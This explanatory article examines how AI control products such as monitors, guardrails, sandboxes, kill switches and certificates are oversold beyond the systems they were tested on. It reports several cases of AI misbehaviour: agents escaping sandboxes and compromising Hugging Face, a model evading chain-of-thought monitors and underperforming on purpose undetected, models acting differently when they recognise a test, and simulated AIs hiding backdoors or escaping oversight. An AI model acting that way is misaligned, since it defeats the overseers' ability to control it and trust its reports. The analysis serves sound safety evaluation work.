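# False assurance from AI control products sold beyond the capabilities they were tested on

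## What is an AI control product, and what is its validated range?

An AI control product is a tool or service sold to limit, watch or stop what an AI system does, whatever the system's aims. Most of these products now deal with AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps by running commands, calling other software or sending messages. The vendor is usually not the company that trained the model.

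Vendors test their products against particular AI systems doing particular work, and the results hold for those conditions. False assurance is more confidence in a protection than the evidence supports. It can arise without anyone lying, for example when a buyer or an official assumes that a test on one system also covers a much more capable one.

### Kinds of product and their buyers

A guardrail is a filter that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one to businesses that run agents on its servers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the filter inspects what passes between an agent and the tools, models and other agents it calls. It looks for harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted in a document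 or web page for the agent to obey. The check runs at a gateway outside the agent's code.

A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that watches another AI system and raises alarms. Apollo Research, which began as an AI safety research organisation, sells one to teams that use coding agents. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes its three stages. Fixed rules approve or refuse the most clear-cut actions, which make up about 55% of all actions in Apollo's own traffic. A cheap language model reads the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a more expensive model, which scores each for severity from 1 to 10 and makes the final decision. The monitor blocks fewer than one action in a thousand.

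Programmers who want to leave a coding agent unattended can buy a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an AI system from everything outside it. Docker's *Sandboxes* gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, so any damage the agent does should affect the virtual machine rather than the laptop. How isolated the agent is depends on which tools, files and network addresses the buyer lets it reach.

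Shut-down tools are called kill switches. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one to businesses that run many agents at once. According to the product's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, one component flags suspicious traffic for a human operator to review. If the operator chooses to quarantine the agent, a second component blocks its access to AI models at every gateway where the customer has installed that component.

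Certificates and insurance are the last category of AI control product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers both. Fortune (2025) described its package as a written standard, audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, and liability cover priced by how safe the agent proves. One customer, the voice-software company ElevenLabs, reported that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to get an insurance policy. The buyer of a certificate pays for grounds to let an agent act, since the certificate itself cannot block any action. Those grounds are also much of what the buyer of a monitor pays for.

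### Two markets

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, sorts such businesses into four groups by their place in the supply chain: tools for frontier models, tools for applications, tools for enterprise deployments, and certification and insurance. A coarser division, based on what the buyer fears, matters more for false assurance.

Businesses that deploy agents mostly fear ordinary errors. The start-up Pretxt describes a customer-service agent that promises an unapproved refund and a financial agent that skips a verification step, and stresses that neither failure needs an attacker. MuleSoft opened its launch post with an agent that loops through tool calls and runs up the bill. Fortune says AIUC's insurance could cover cases such as a sales agent exposing a customer's personal data or an assistant misquoting tax information. The agents in these examples make mistakes, are badly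 configured or are deceived by an outsider, but they are not trying to get past the product.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, share those worries and also worry that a capable system might work against its limits. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes their concern that a misaligned model, one whose aims diverge from its developer's, could use its access to internal work to sabotage research into its own risks. The companies therefore have separate models read transcripts of agents' actions and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers.

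OpenAI went further in August 2026, after an incident in which agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with detectors on the model's internal activity and escalates to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. Developers build many of these tools themselves, but they also buy outside help. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired the start-up Irregular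 to stress-test their models.

Some vendors serve both groups. Apollo sells its monitor to software teams and, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, has also run a pilot campaign to test Anthropic's own monitor for coding agents. The sales material mixes the two markets more freely than the evidence justifies. Apollo's announcement of Watcher Live begins with agents that escaped test environments and broke into real organisations. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) also cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures when presenting a tool that checks office agents against company policy. Such incidents are good evidence that a danger exists, but not that a given product would have stopped it.

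The mixing has a commercial reason. In a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned that frontier developers may be too small a market, and that a vendor may therefore drift towards enterprise customers "without a clear transfer argument", meaning without a reason to think that what works for those customers will work on the systems it set out to make safe. He says the whole business idea depends on the assumption of transfer. He expects the assumption to hold for monitoring in particular, but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

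### The validated range

The validated range of a product is the set of AI systems, tasks and settings for which tests support the vendor's claim. Its limits depend on the ability of the system that the product had to contain, on the tasks and setting of the test, and on how hard the tester tried to make the product fail. A claim that respects them has this form:

*The product's failure rate is at most e, against systems in class C, in setting S.*

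The letter e stands for a defined kind of failure, such as the share of dangerous actions that a monitor lets through. Class C covers what the AI systems can do and whether they are trying to evade the product. Setting S includes the work, the agent's tools and network access, and the product's configuration.

Safety engineers have long written claims with such limits attached. The UK AI Safety Institute defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment", and Anthropic adopted this definition for its own sketches. The definition needs no C, because a safety case concerns one system. But a control product is separate from the system it limits, so the customer can change the system without changing the product. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) comes close to the full form, asking researchers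 to specify the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which each study's findings should hold, and what further evidence would extend them.

Safety results from one setting may not hold in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that models scored worse on safety tests under one arrangement of the surrounding software, which divides a task among several workers. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because developers train models to behave safely in the plain question-and-answer format that most tests use. The experiment tested the models' own conduct, not an added control product, but a guardrail or monitor tuned on one format faces the same difficulty when the format changes.

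The formula has no separate term for the tester's effort because e already depends on it. A test measures the failure rate only on attacks the tester thought of, so a lazy tester produces a low number. According to Axios, the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Axios also reports Anthropic's own figures for a monitor that caught about half of malicious behaviour. Of 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, the monitor missed half of them in every run and reliably caught only 8. An opponent who could tell which attacks the monitor missed could choose those and evade it more often than the average implies.

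Sample size also limits how low e can be. If a monitor misses nothing in 300 independent trials, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence) still allows a true miss rate of 1%. That bound applies only to attacks from the same pool as the 300. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for any inference from test to use: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs seen in use, and success must reflect a general property of the system, not that it has learned to pass the test. Running more of the same tests can satisfy only the first condition.

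An overclaim states or implies that a product protects outside its validated range. Usually it leaves e unchanged but widens C or S without saying so. For example, a vendor measures a 2% failure rate against last year's customer-service agents in a retail chat system, then advertises the product as "98% effective" to anyone who runs agents. The measurement hasn't changed, but the claim now covers all agents instead of the few that were tested.

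### A monitor moved to a new agent

Apollo's monitor, Watcher Live, is a useful example because Apollo has published so much about it. In its default configuration, it caught 92.9% of high-severity actions and blocked no harmless ones. Apollo built the test set of 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions by inserting failures of chosen severity into records of real coding work. Stated in full, the claim would be that the monitor misses about 7% of high-severity actions (e) when coding agents like those in the records commit them (C) in software development under the default models and threshold (S). Apollo does not name the agents behind the records. It also chose the monitor's models and threshold by their results on these same evaluations, so the monitor probably performs slightly worse than the reported figure, even within its validated range.

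A company that bought the monitor for a coding assistant might connect it a year later to a research agent, a more capable model that plans experiments, runs them for days and writes up the results. Apollo's software kit allows this because it also accepts non-coding agents.

The parts of the claim that need no judgement still hold for a different agent. A fixed rule that blocks a certain command will block it whichever agent issues it. If the new connection sends every action through the monitor before running it, the monitor will still receive every action, though the company has to check that once. Apollo reports a 100% detection rate for the two most severe levels, which include destroying production data and sending money. This gives some reason to expect that the monitor would catch another agent doing the same things openly, though that is a sensible inference rather than a measurement.

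The 7% miss rate does not hold for the new agent, even before accounting for its greater ability, because a miss rate is an average that depends on the mix of failures. In an invented example, the monitor misses 5% of direct damage, such as deleted files, and 25% of cases in which the agent has quietly stopped following its instructions. Its overall miss rate is 7% if 90% of failures are direct damage, but 17% if only 40% are, even though its miss rate for each kind stays the same. Apollo itself expects that as agents run longer and with more autonomy, the mix will shift towards failures in which the user's intent no longer guides the agent.

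The product does not cover some of the research agent's failures. Apollo reasonably excluded overstated research results from its blocking monitor, because a slower check can catch them. This failure is minor for a coding assistant, but it may be the most important one for a research agent. The published figures for false alarms and running costs also come from coding sessions, so they would need to be measured again for a research agent.

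The validated range also depends on the agent's ability. Apollo's pipeline inserted the failures, so no agent selected them with the monitor in mind. An agent that can disguise a harmful step as routine work belongs to a different class C, for which the test gives no figure. The company might respond by putting a stronger model inside the monitor, as Apollo permits. Apollo expects its product to improve as models' judgement improves, and it may well be right, but a monitor with a new model is a new product with an unknown e that also has to be tested.

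### How false assurance arises

A buyer can end up with too much confidence by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest case is a false claim, where the product fails more often than the vendor states on the systems and in the setting the vendor names. Even then, whether the claim is false can depend on details. MuleSoft's launch post promises that once an operator quarantines an agent, no gateway in the system will route its traffic. The documentation limits this to gateways where the customer has applied the kill-switch policy, so the promise is true only for customers who applied the policy to every gateway. Axios quotes a stronger claim from the company: "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Neither the launch post nor the documentation reports a test against an agent that tried to evade the order, so an outsider cannot tell whether this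 claim is true.

Other claims are true but imply too much. AWS promises "consistent enforcement regardless of agent autonomy", and since the check runs outside the agent's code, it may run every time. A hurried reader takes this to mean that the filter works equally well against every agent, which is a claim about e that AWS has not made. Product names can also imply too much. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* accurately documents a feature that stops the same record from repeatedly triggering an agent, which saves the customer needless charges. Few people would guess that from "kill switch". A short clarification can prevent this kind of misunderstanding. Okta's support page, for example, states that its kill switch is a manual action that no policy violation or odd behaviour will trigger. The general remedy is a range statement, a published account of what a vendor tested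 the product against and the limits of its claim.

A claim can also be true and carefully worded but out of date. If the developer releases a stronger model and the customer switches to it, C has changed even though the product and the brochure have not. Sysdig, the vendor in Help Net Security's report, points out that an agent can also pick up a new skill or connection halfway through a job. The product therefore needs revalidation, or repeat testing, when the AI system or its setting changes, and somebody has to decide how large a change requires it. OpenAI ties its own safeguards to each model's capabilities and operating environment. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability. It then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, where the earlier rule had covered only training and evaluation. A vendor can give its customers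 a similar trigger by writing an expiry condition into the claim. The condition names an event, such as the arrival of a more capable model, after which the old figure no longer counts until someone repeats the test.

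## Why can a control that worked on weaker AI systems fail on stronger ones?

Evidence that a control product worked on one model is weaker for a more capable model, which can do things the tested model could not. Some of those abilities appear suddenly. The stronger model may also reason better than the monitor, or detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The product may still work, and a stronger model may attempt fewer dangerous actions because it follows instructions better.

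### A test covers only what the tested system could do

To measure how often a monitor misses dangerous actions, a tester needs a supply of dangerous actions. They may come from an AI system, from human attackers or from attack software, and the supply never contains anything that its source could not produce. As in the example of the research agent, the overall miss rate is an average over the mix of actions:

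*e = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ*

Each m is the monitor's miss rate for one kind of dangerous action, and each w is that kind's share of all dangerous actions. If the tested system could not perform one kind of action, the w for that kind was zero and the tester learned nothing about the corresponding m.

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of crude dangerous actions and 10% of disguised ones. If 90% of the tested agent's dangerous actions are crude and the rest are disguised, the test gives a miss rate of 2.8%. A stronger agent then adds a new kind of dangerous action, which the monitor misses 80% of the time. If this new kind makes up 15% of the agent's attempts, the overall miss rate rises to 14.4%, even though the monitor still catches crude and disguised actions at the same rates as before.

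The choice of attacker matters in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model drop its refusals. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score badly. For half of the prompts, OpenAI used an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, to check that Astra could resist more than familiar attacks. This is sensible, but it still tests Astra only against attackers available in 2026.

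According to the same document, Astra resisted prompt injection 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. A stronger model can therefore make part of a guardrail's job easier. The remaining 0.21% still matters if attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and cheaper AI labour makes that many attempts easier to afford.

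### What the NIST result proves

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. He summarised it as showing that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof is narrower than this summary sounds and does not show that every guardrail on the market must fail.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that confirms a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. He adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument runs as follows:

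1. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n".
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
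4. This program is short, because n is the only part of it that grows, and writing n down takes about log₂ n bits. For large n the program is shorter than n.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n would output a prompt that only longer programs can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

The unprovable truth concerns the length of the shortest program that generates a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about that program, so the theorem alone doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. For example, a finite guardrail that blocked every prompt would be impossible to evade, although it would also be useless.

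The conclusion also depends on a premise that Vassilev argues for separately and persuasively, that useful guardrails must let ordinary requests through and language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to separate harmful requests from harmless ones without error. He also extends his theorem to real systems, which limit prompt length, and points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt within that limit. For a buyer, these practical points are stronger reasons for doubt than the theorem.

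Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, his proof gives no failure rate. It applies equally to weak and strong AI systems, so it cannot show that a guardrail gets worse as they improve. Vassilev counts controls on networks and servers among his checkers, but the attacks he analyses arrive as prompts, so the proof does not establish how well a sandbox holds against an agent that runs code. The proof does not provide a method of attack, and NIST says it is still possible to make deployed systems hard to exploit.

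Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly and planning for quick recovery. His aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. A model that is better at finding weaknesses lowers that cost, so an unchanged guardrail that was too expensive to break last year may be affordable to break this year.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Many dangerous tasks require many steps in sequence, and a system that fails at any step fails the whole task. If a task has ten steps and the system completes each with probability q, it finishes the task with probability q¹⁰. That is about 0.1% at q = 0.5, 11% at q = 0.8 and 35% at q = 0.9. The system's ability to do each step improves gradually, but a tester who records only finished tasks would see almost no successes and then a sudden increase. At q = 0.5, a tester who ran 300 trials would have about a three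 in four chance of seeing no successes.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) build such a threshold into their model of how general ability turns into skill at a particular task. Below the threshold, extra ability makes no difference, and their example is the average toddler, who never wins at chess. Above it, skill rises with ability until no further improvement is possible, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always tie. They checked this by asking language models to write programs that played a simple counting game. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad, better models wrote better programs, and the gains stopped once models had found the perfect strategy.

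Extrapolating from the flat region can mislead. A vendor could test a product against three successive models, see no change in the results and conclude that the product works regardless of the model's ability, when all three models were below the minimum. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model solved the hardest tasks on its public benchmark of sandbox escapes. But a model released within two months of publication saturated the benchmark when given a larger computing budget.

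Some developers write thresholds into their safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Both conditions describe complete tasks, so a tester who also records how far a model gets before it fails would have earlier warning than one who waits for a complete attack.

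### When the monitor is weaker than the system it watches

A vendor usually wants a monitor to be cheap, because it has to read everything the agent does, so the monitor may well use a weaker model than the agent. Engels and colleagues studied how much this matters by making AI models play against each other. They call the overseer the Guard and its opponent, which tries to defeat the oversight, the Houdini. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

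*p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))*

where E_G is the Guard's rating at the game and E_H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and estimated how many points of game skill each extra point of general ability added. This rate determines how much a monitor's chance of winning falls when it faces a stronger agent. Suppose a monitor and an agent start out evenly matched, and the customer replaces the agent with one that scores 200 points higher in general ability. If each of those points adds a full point of skill at evasion, the monitor's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. If each adds only a quarter of a point, the chance drops to 43%.

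The exchange rates were quite different across the four games. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid exposure while secretly eliminating villagers, until only one of the five is left | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
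| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer, against an opposing debater | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company over five simulated months | The monitor improves, the escaping AI hardly at all | 9.4% |

The Debate result is unimpressive, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. All four estimates also assume the best possible arrangement of overseers. Under the paper's nested oversight scheme, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and every check must succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success, and calculated the figures from lines fitted to the game results rather than by counting wins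 in contests across a 400-point gap.

In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10.0% must come from extending the fitted lines. Stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their hidden functions worked. Once a function worked, a stronger model was no better at hiding it from the Guard. If a control product faced this pattern, more attempts would succeed without any increase in deception.

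Real products differ from the games in ways that can make monitoring harder or easier. The Houdinis deceived because they were prompted to, and the escaping AI in Wargames only described its actions to another model, which determined the outcome. The hidden functions were in short programs and were often obvious to humans. A real agent could spread its work across many files and several days, making it harder to monitor. But real monitors usually work alongside other controls, such as fixed rules and restricted permissions, which stop some actions regardless of who attempts them. A vendor can also use a stronger model in the monitor.

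The games are therefore good evidence that a gap in ability can weaken oversight and that the size of the effect depends on the task, but they can't be used to estimate any product's failure rate. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer more than it helped the Houdini, which favours vendors who keep upgrading their monitors. It also means that a customer who upgrades the agent but keeps last year's model as the monitor has the worst combination.

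### Reasoning that a monitor can no longer read

A monitor can detect only what shows up in the information it receives. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, has been an unusually good source of evidence about what a model is trying to do. Developers' own monitors rely on it, and a vendor's monitor can use it too if the developer shares it.

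OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and on some sabotage tasks it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports that monitorability fell at most output lengths.

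In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the models were very bad at following these instructions, which suggested that reading their reasoning was still a workable safeguard. Six months later, Forkast reported that OpenAI's measure of models' control over their reasoning had risen from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The March result fairly described the models OpenAI had tested, but a buyer who applied it to AI models in general would have been wrong by September.

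Part of the concern is Astra's design, which uses what Fortune (2026) calls looped Transformers. These pass the model's work through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year, monitoring a model's reasoning will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it.

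Some evidence also suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol, so less evidence of intent does not necessarily mean more danger. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is harder to interpret, because a model can receive fewer flags by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch.

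The loss affects some monitors more than others. Forkast reports that monitoring based on actions alone improved with Astra. A product that monitors commands and network traffic may therefore be as useful as before, while one that relies on the model's written reasoning needs retesting. A buyer who knows only that a product is an "AI monitor" cannot tell whether it needs retesting.

### Systems that recognise a test

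Every test of a live AI system relies on the system acting in the test as it would in use. A weak system mostly does, because it cannot tell the two apart. A stronger one may notice signs of a test, such as an artificial company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high setting for reasoning effort.

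A model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would, in which case the result still holds. But if it behaves better when it recognises a test, the result can understate how often it misbehaves in use. For example, if a model recognises 41.1% of test cases, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 5.9%. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in use is 10%, or 1.7 times the measured rate. The error could be larger if the model misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was watching.

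OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. OpenAI currently detects metagaming only when the model writes it down. If models write less of their reasoning in a readable form, OpenAI could detect less metagaming even if they do it just as much. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

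The problem is worst for tests that rely on the AI system to produce the dangerous behaviour. A vendor can avoid it by inserting failures into existing records, as Apollo did for Watcher Live, because the system cannot react to a test added after it has acted. But the tester, rather than the system, then decides what the failures look like. A careful vendor would use both methods and report the results separately.

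### How quickly a test result ages

A certificate or test report usually has a date on it, so it is worth asking how far AI systems move while it remains valid. One common measure of progress is the length of task that an AI system can complete, counted in the time that the task would take a human. If this length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

*2^(t/d)*

If the length of tasks the best AI systems can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold over the life of a one-year certificate. A certificate issued when those systems could do two-hour tasks would still be valid when they could do 16-hour tasks. With quarterly tests, task length would grow only about 1.7-fold between tests. The time an audit takes also matters. If it takes two months, the systems it covered are 14 months old when the one-year certificate expires, and task length has grown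 about 11-fold.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Marchand and colleagues cite an older estimate of about seven months, which gives a factor of 3.3 over a year and about 1.3 over a quarter. Even at that slower rate, the capabilities of AI systems would change a lot before a yearly certificate expired.

These factors describe the best systems available. A customer who keeps the same model for a year sees none of that growth until an upgrade brings all of it in a single day. A fixed expiry date is therefore a poor substitute for an expiry condition tied to the model. It is useful as a backstop for customers who do not know when their supplier has changed the model, and for products that must withstand outside attackers, who can upgrade at any time.

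Task length is also only a rough measure of a model's ability to defeat a control, so an eightfold increase does not make a monitor eight times more likely to fail. A model may complete longer tasks because it recovers better from its own mistakes, which is weak evidence that it can deceive anyone. Longer tasks also contain more actions, giving a monitor more chances to detect a problem. In Backdoor Code, better models produced more working backdoors without getting better at hiding them.

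Judging a model by the length of the tasks it can complete can also miss danger. An agent that can't work for 16 hours may still need only a few minutes to find a security flaw in its sandbox. Nobody could have predicted from task length alone that control over written reasoning would jump from 16.1% to 60.9% between two models. Defenders' tools also improve, because a vendor can use the same new models to find weaknesses and judge actions. Calculations based on task length are therefore a reason to retest a control, but only the new test can measure its failure rate.

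### Could any control hold against a superintelligent system?

Even if controls weaken as AI systems improve, some may still be useful against a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose this as a hypothesis in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, though they say perfect safeguards may not be feasible. They argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information and physics, so engineers can design safeguards that rely on those limits.

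In their main illustration, an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept a message between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add protections. They move the keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a secret random key of the same length that is used only once.

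The one-time pad is an example of a protection that does not depend on the attacker's ability. To someone without the key, the scrambled text could equally well encode any message of the same length, so no AI, however intelligent, can learn anything about the content from it.

AIvan could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that requiring several people to approve an action makes it harder. If AIvan had a 20% chance of persuading each of three people, and the chances were independent, it would persuade all three less than 1% of the time. The real chance would probably be higher, since an argument that works on one colleague may well work on the next. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect such defences to demand more effort from attackers, increase the chance of detection and give defenders time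 to respond, but they do not claim that the defences are unbreakable.

One objection is that ordinary human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm reached equipment that its owners had disconnected from the internet, and people have often given away secrets that no codebreaker could have recovered. A second objection is that defenders would have to reassess their protections repeatedly and install better ones across many power stations, laboratories and weapons systems, which could take years. If AI systems improved quickly, the work would not be finished in time.

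The critic is right that a physical or mathematical limit protects only the part of a system it applies to. A one-time pad protects a message even if the people around it are careless, unless one of them reveals the key. RAND's hypothesis allows for imperfect defences, so this doesn't refute it, but nobody has yet tested the hypothesis against the kind of system it describes.

Control products face a more immediate difficulty, because a customer who buys an agent wants to give it access to files, tools and colleagues, whereas Alice and Bob want to keep AIvan out. A person or system must then judge which of the agent's actions are acceptable, and no law of physics makes that judgement reliable. Physical limits can still protect particular assets, such as an offline backup or a key that the agent never receives. A vendor could reasonably claim that an agent without the key cannot forge a signature,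 whichever model the customer installs later. The vendor would still have to test whether the agent can persuade the people who hold the key to sign for it.

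## What do vendors' claims and dashboards leave out?

To judge a test result, a buyer needs to know who ran the test, what the opponent could do and how much harmless work the product blocked. Headline figures often omit at least one of these, although some vendors supply the missing details further down the page. Dashboards count only what the product detected, so they leave out anything it missed.

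### A perfect score against 831 escape attempts

The American company VectorCertain announced in *An AI Escaped Its Sandbox, Emailed a Researcher* (2026) that its product SecureAgent had stopped all 831 sandbox-escape attempts in a test. SecureAgent is a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes and allows or blocks it. VectorCertain presented the result as an answer to a real incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview escaped a test sandbox after researchers had told it to try, and then emailed one of them.

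VectorCertain ran the test itself, using 1,000 scenarios that it created in seven categories. Of these, 831 were escape attempts and 169 were legitimate operations. The company labels almost every result "VectorCertain Internal", so a careful reader can tell where the figures come from. But it also calls itself the only company to have "independently validated" such protection, across five frameworks. Some of these are other organisations' methods, such as the one that MITRE, an American non-profit, uses in its public tests of security products. VectorCertain applied that method to its own product, and its disclaimer distinguishes its score from an official MITRE one. According to *MITRE Cybersecurity Evaluation Reveals Industry-Wide Protection Gaps, VectorCertain Claims 100% Block Rate*, the company has enrolled in a MITRE round for independent verification.

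The announcement does not establish that SecureAgent was tested against a live frontier model. VectorCertain generated the scenarios through Anthropic's Claude API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude models. *VectorCertain Validates 100% Detection and Prevention Against Anthropic's Mythos AI Threat Vectors* says the company also ran them through the API. Neither account identifies the Claude model or describes an agent that worked inside a real sandbox, encountered SecureAgent and then tried another approach. SecureAgent was probably not tested against Mythos, since VectorCertain has no affiliation with Anthropic and notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release.

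VectorCertain cites a benchmark of sandbox escapes by Marchand and colleagues, who ran the kind of test that is missing here. They gave AI agents a command line inside a container and asked them to retrieve a protected file from the machine outside it. The agents found four ways out that the researchers had not anticipated. VectorCertain presents this study as independent confirmation of its own results, but the study measured whether models could escape and did not test whether SecureAgent could stop them.

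The name Mythos makes the result sound stronger than it is. VectorCertain calls its test programme the MYTHOS certification, and its founder, Joseph Conroy, said the company had "tested exactly this sequence", meaning the escape and the email, 831 times. The company's own breakdown does not support this, because only one of the seven categories, with 142 scenarios, covers escapes that combine several steps as Mythos did. The other six each cover a single type of escape. VectorCertain later clarified that it had itself arranged findings from Anthropic's system card into a list of seven Mythos threats, which include sandbox escape, and that Anthropic had published no such list.

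None of this suggests that VectorCertain invented its results or meant to deceive anyone, but a reader can still come away believing that SecureAgent has beaten Mythos. The qualifications are easily lost when others repeat the claim. *VectorCertain Validates 100% Detection and Prevention of AI Sandbox Escape Attempts* (Newsworthy Staff, 2026), a news version published the same day, repeated the perfect score without mentioning that the tests were internal.

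### What zero failures can prove

If a product's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

With no failures in 831 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.36%, or about one in 277. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty.

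VectorCertain uses a similar calculation to claim a success rate of at least 99.65%, at 99.7% confidence, based on 5,857 attacks across all seven threats. That figure is cautious, because the same formula, with 0.3% in place of 5%, gives 99.9% for that many attacks without a miss. For the 831 escape attempts alone, the formula gives 99.3%.

The bound is looser for any one kind of escape. If the attempts were spread evenly across the seven categories, each had about 119, and no failures in 119 attempts gives an upper bound of 2.5%. The test therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 40 for multi-step escapes, the kind that made Mythos famous.

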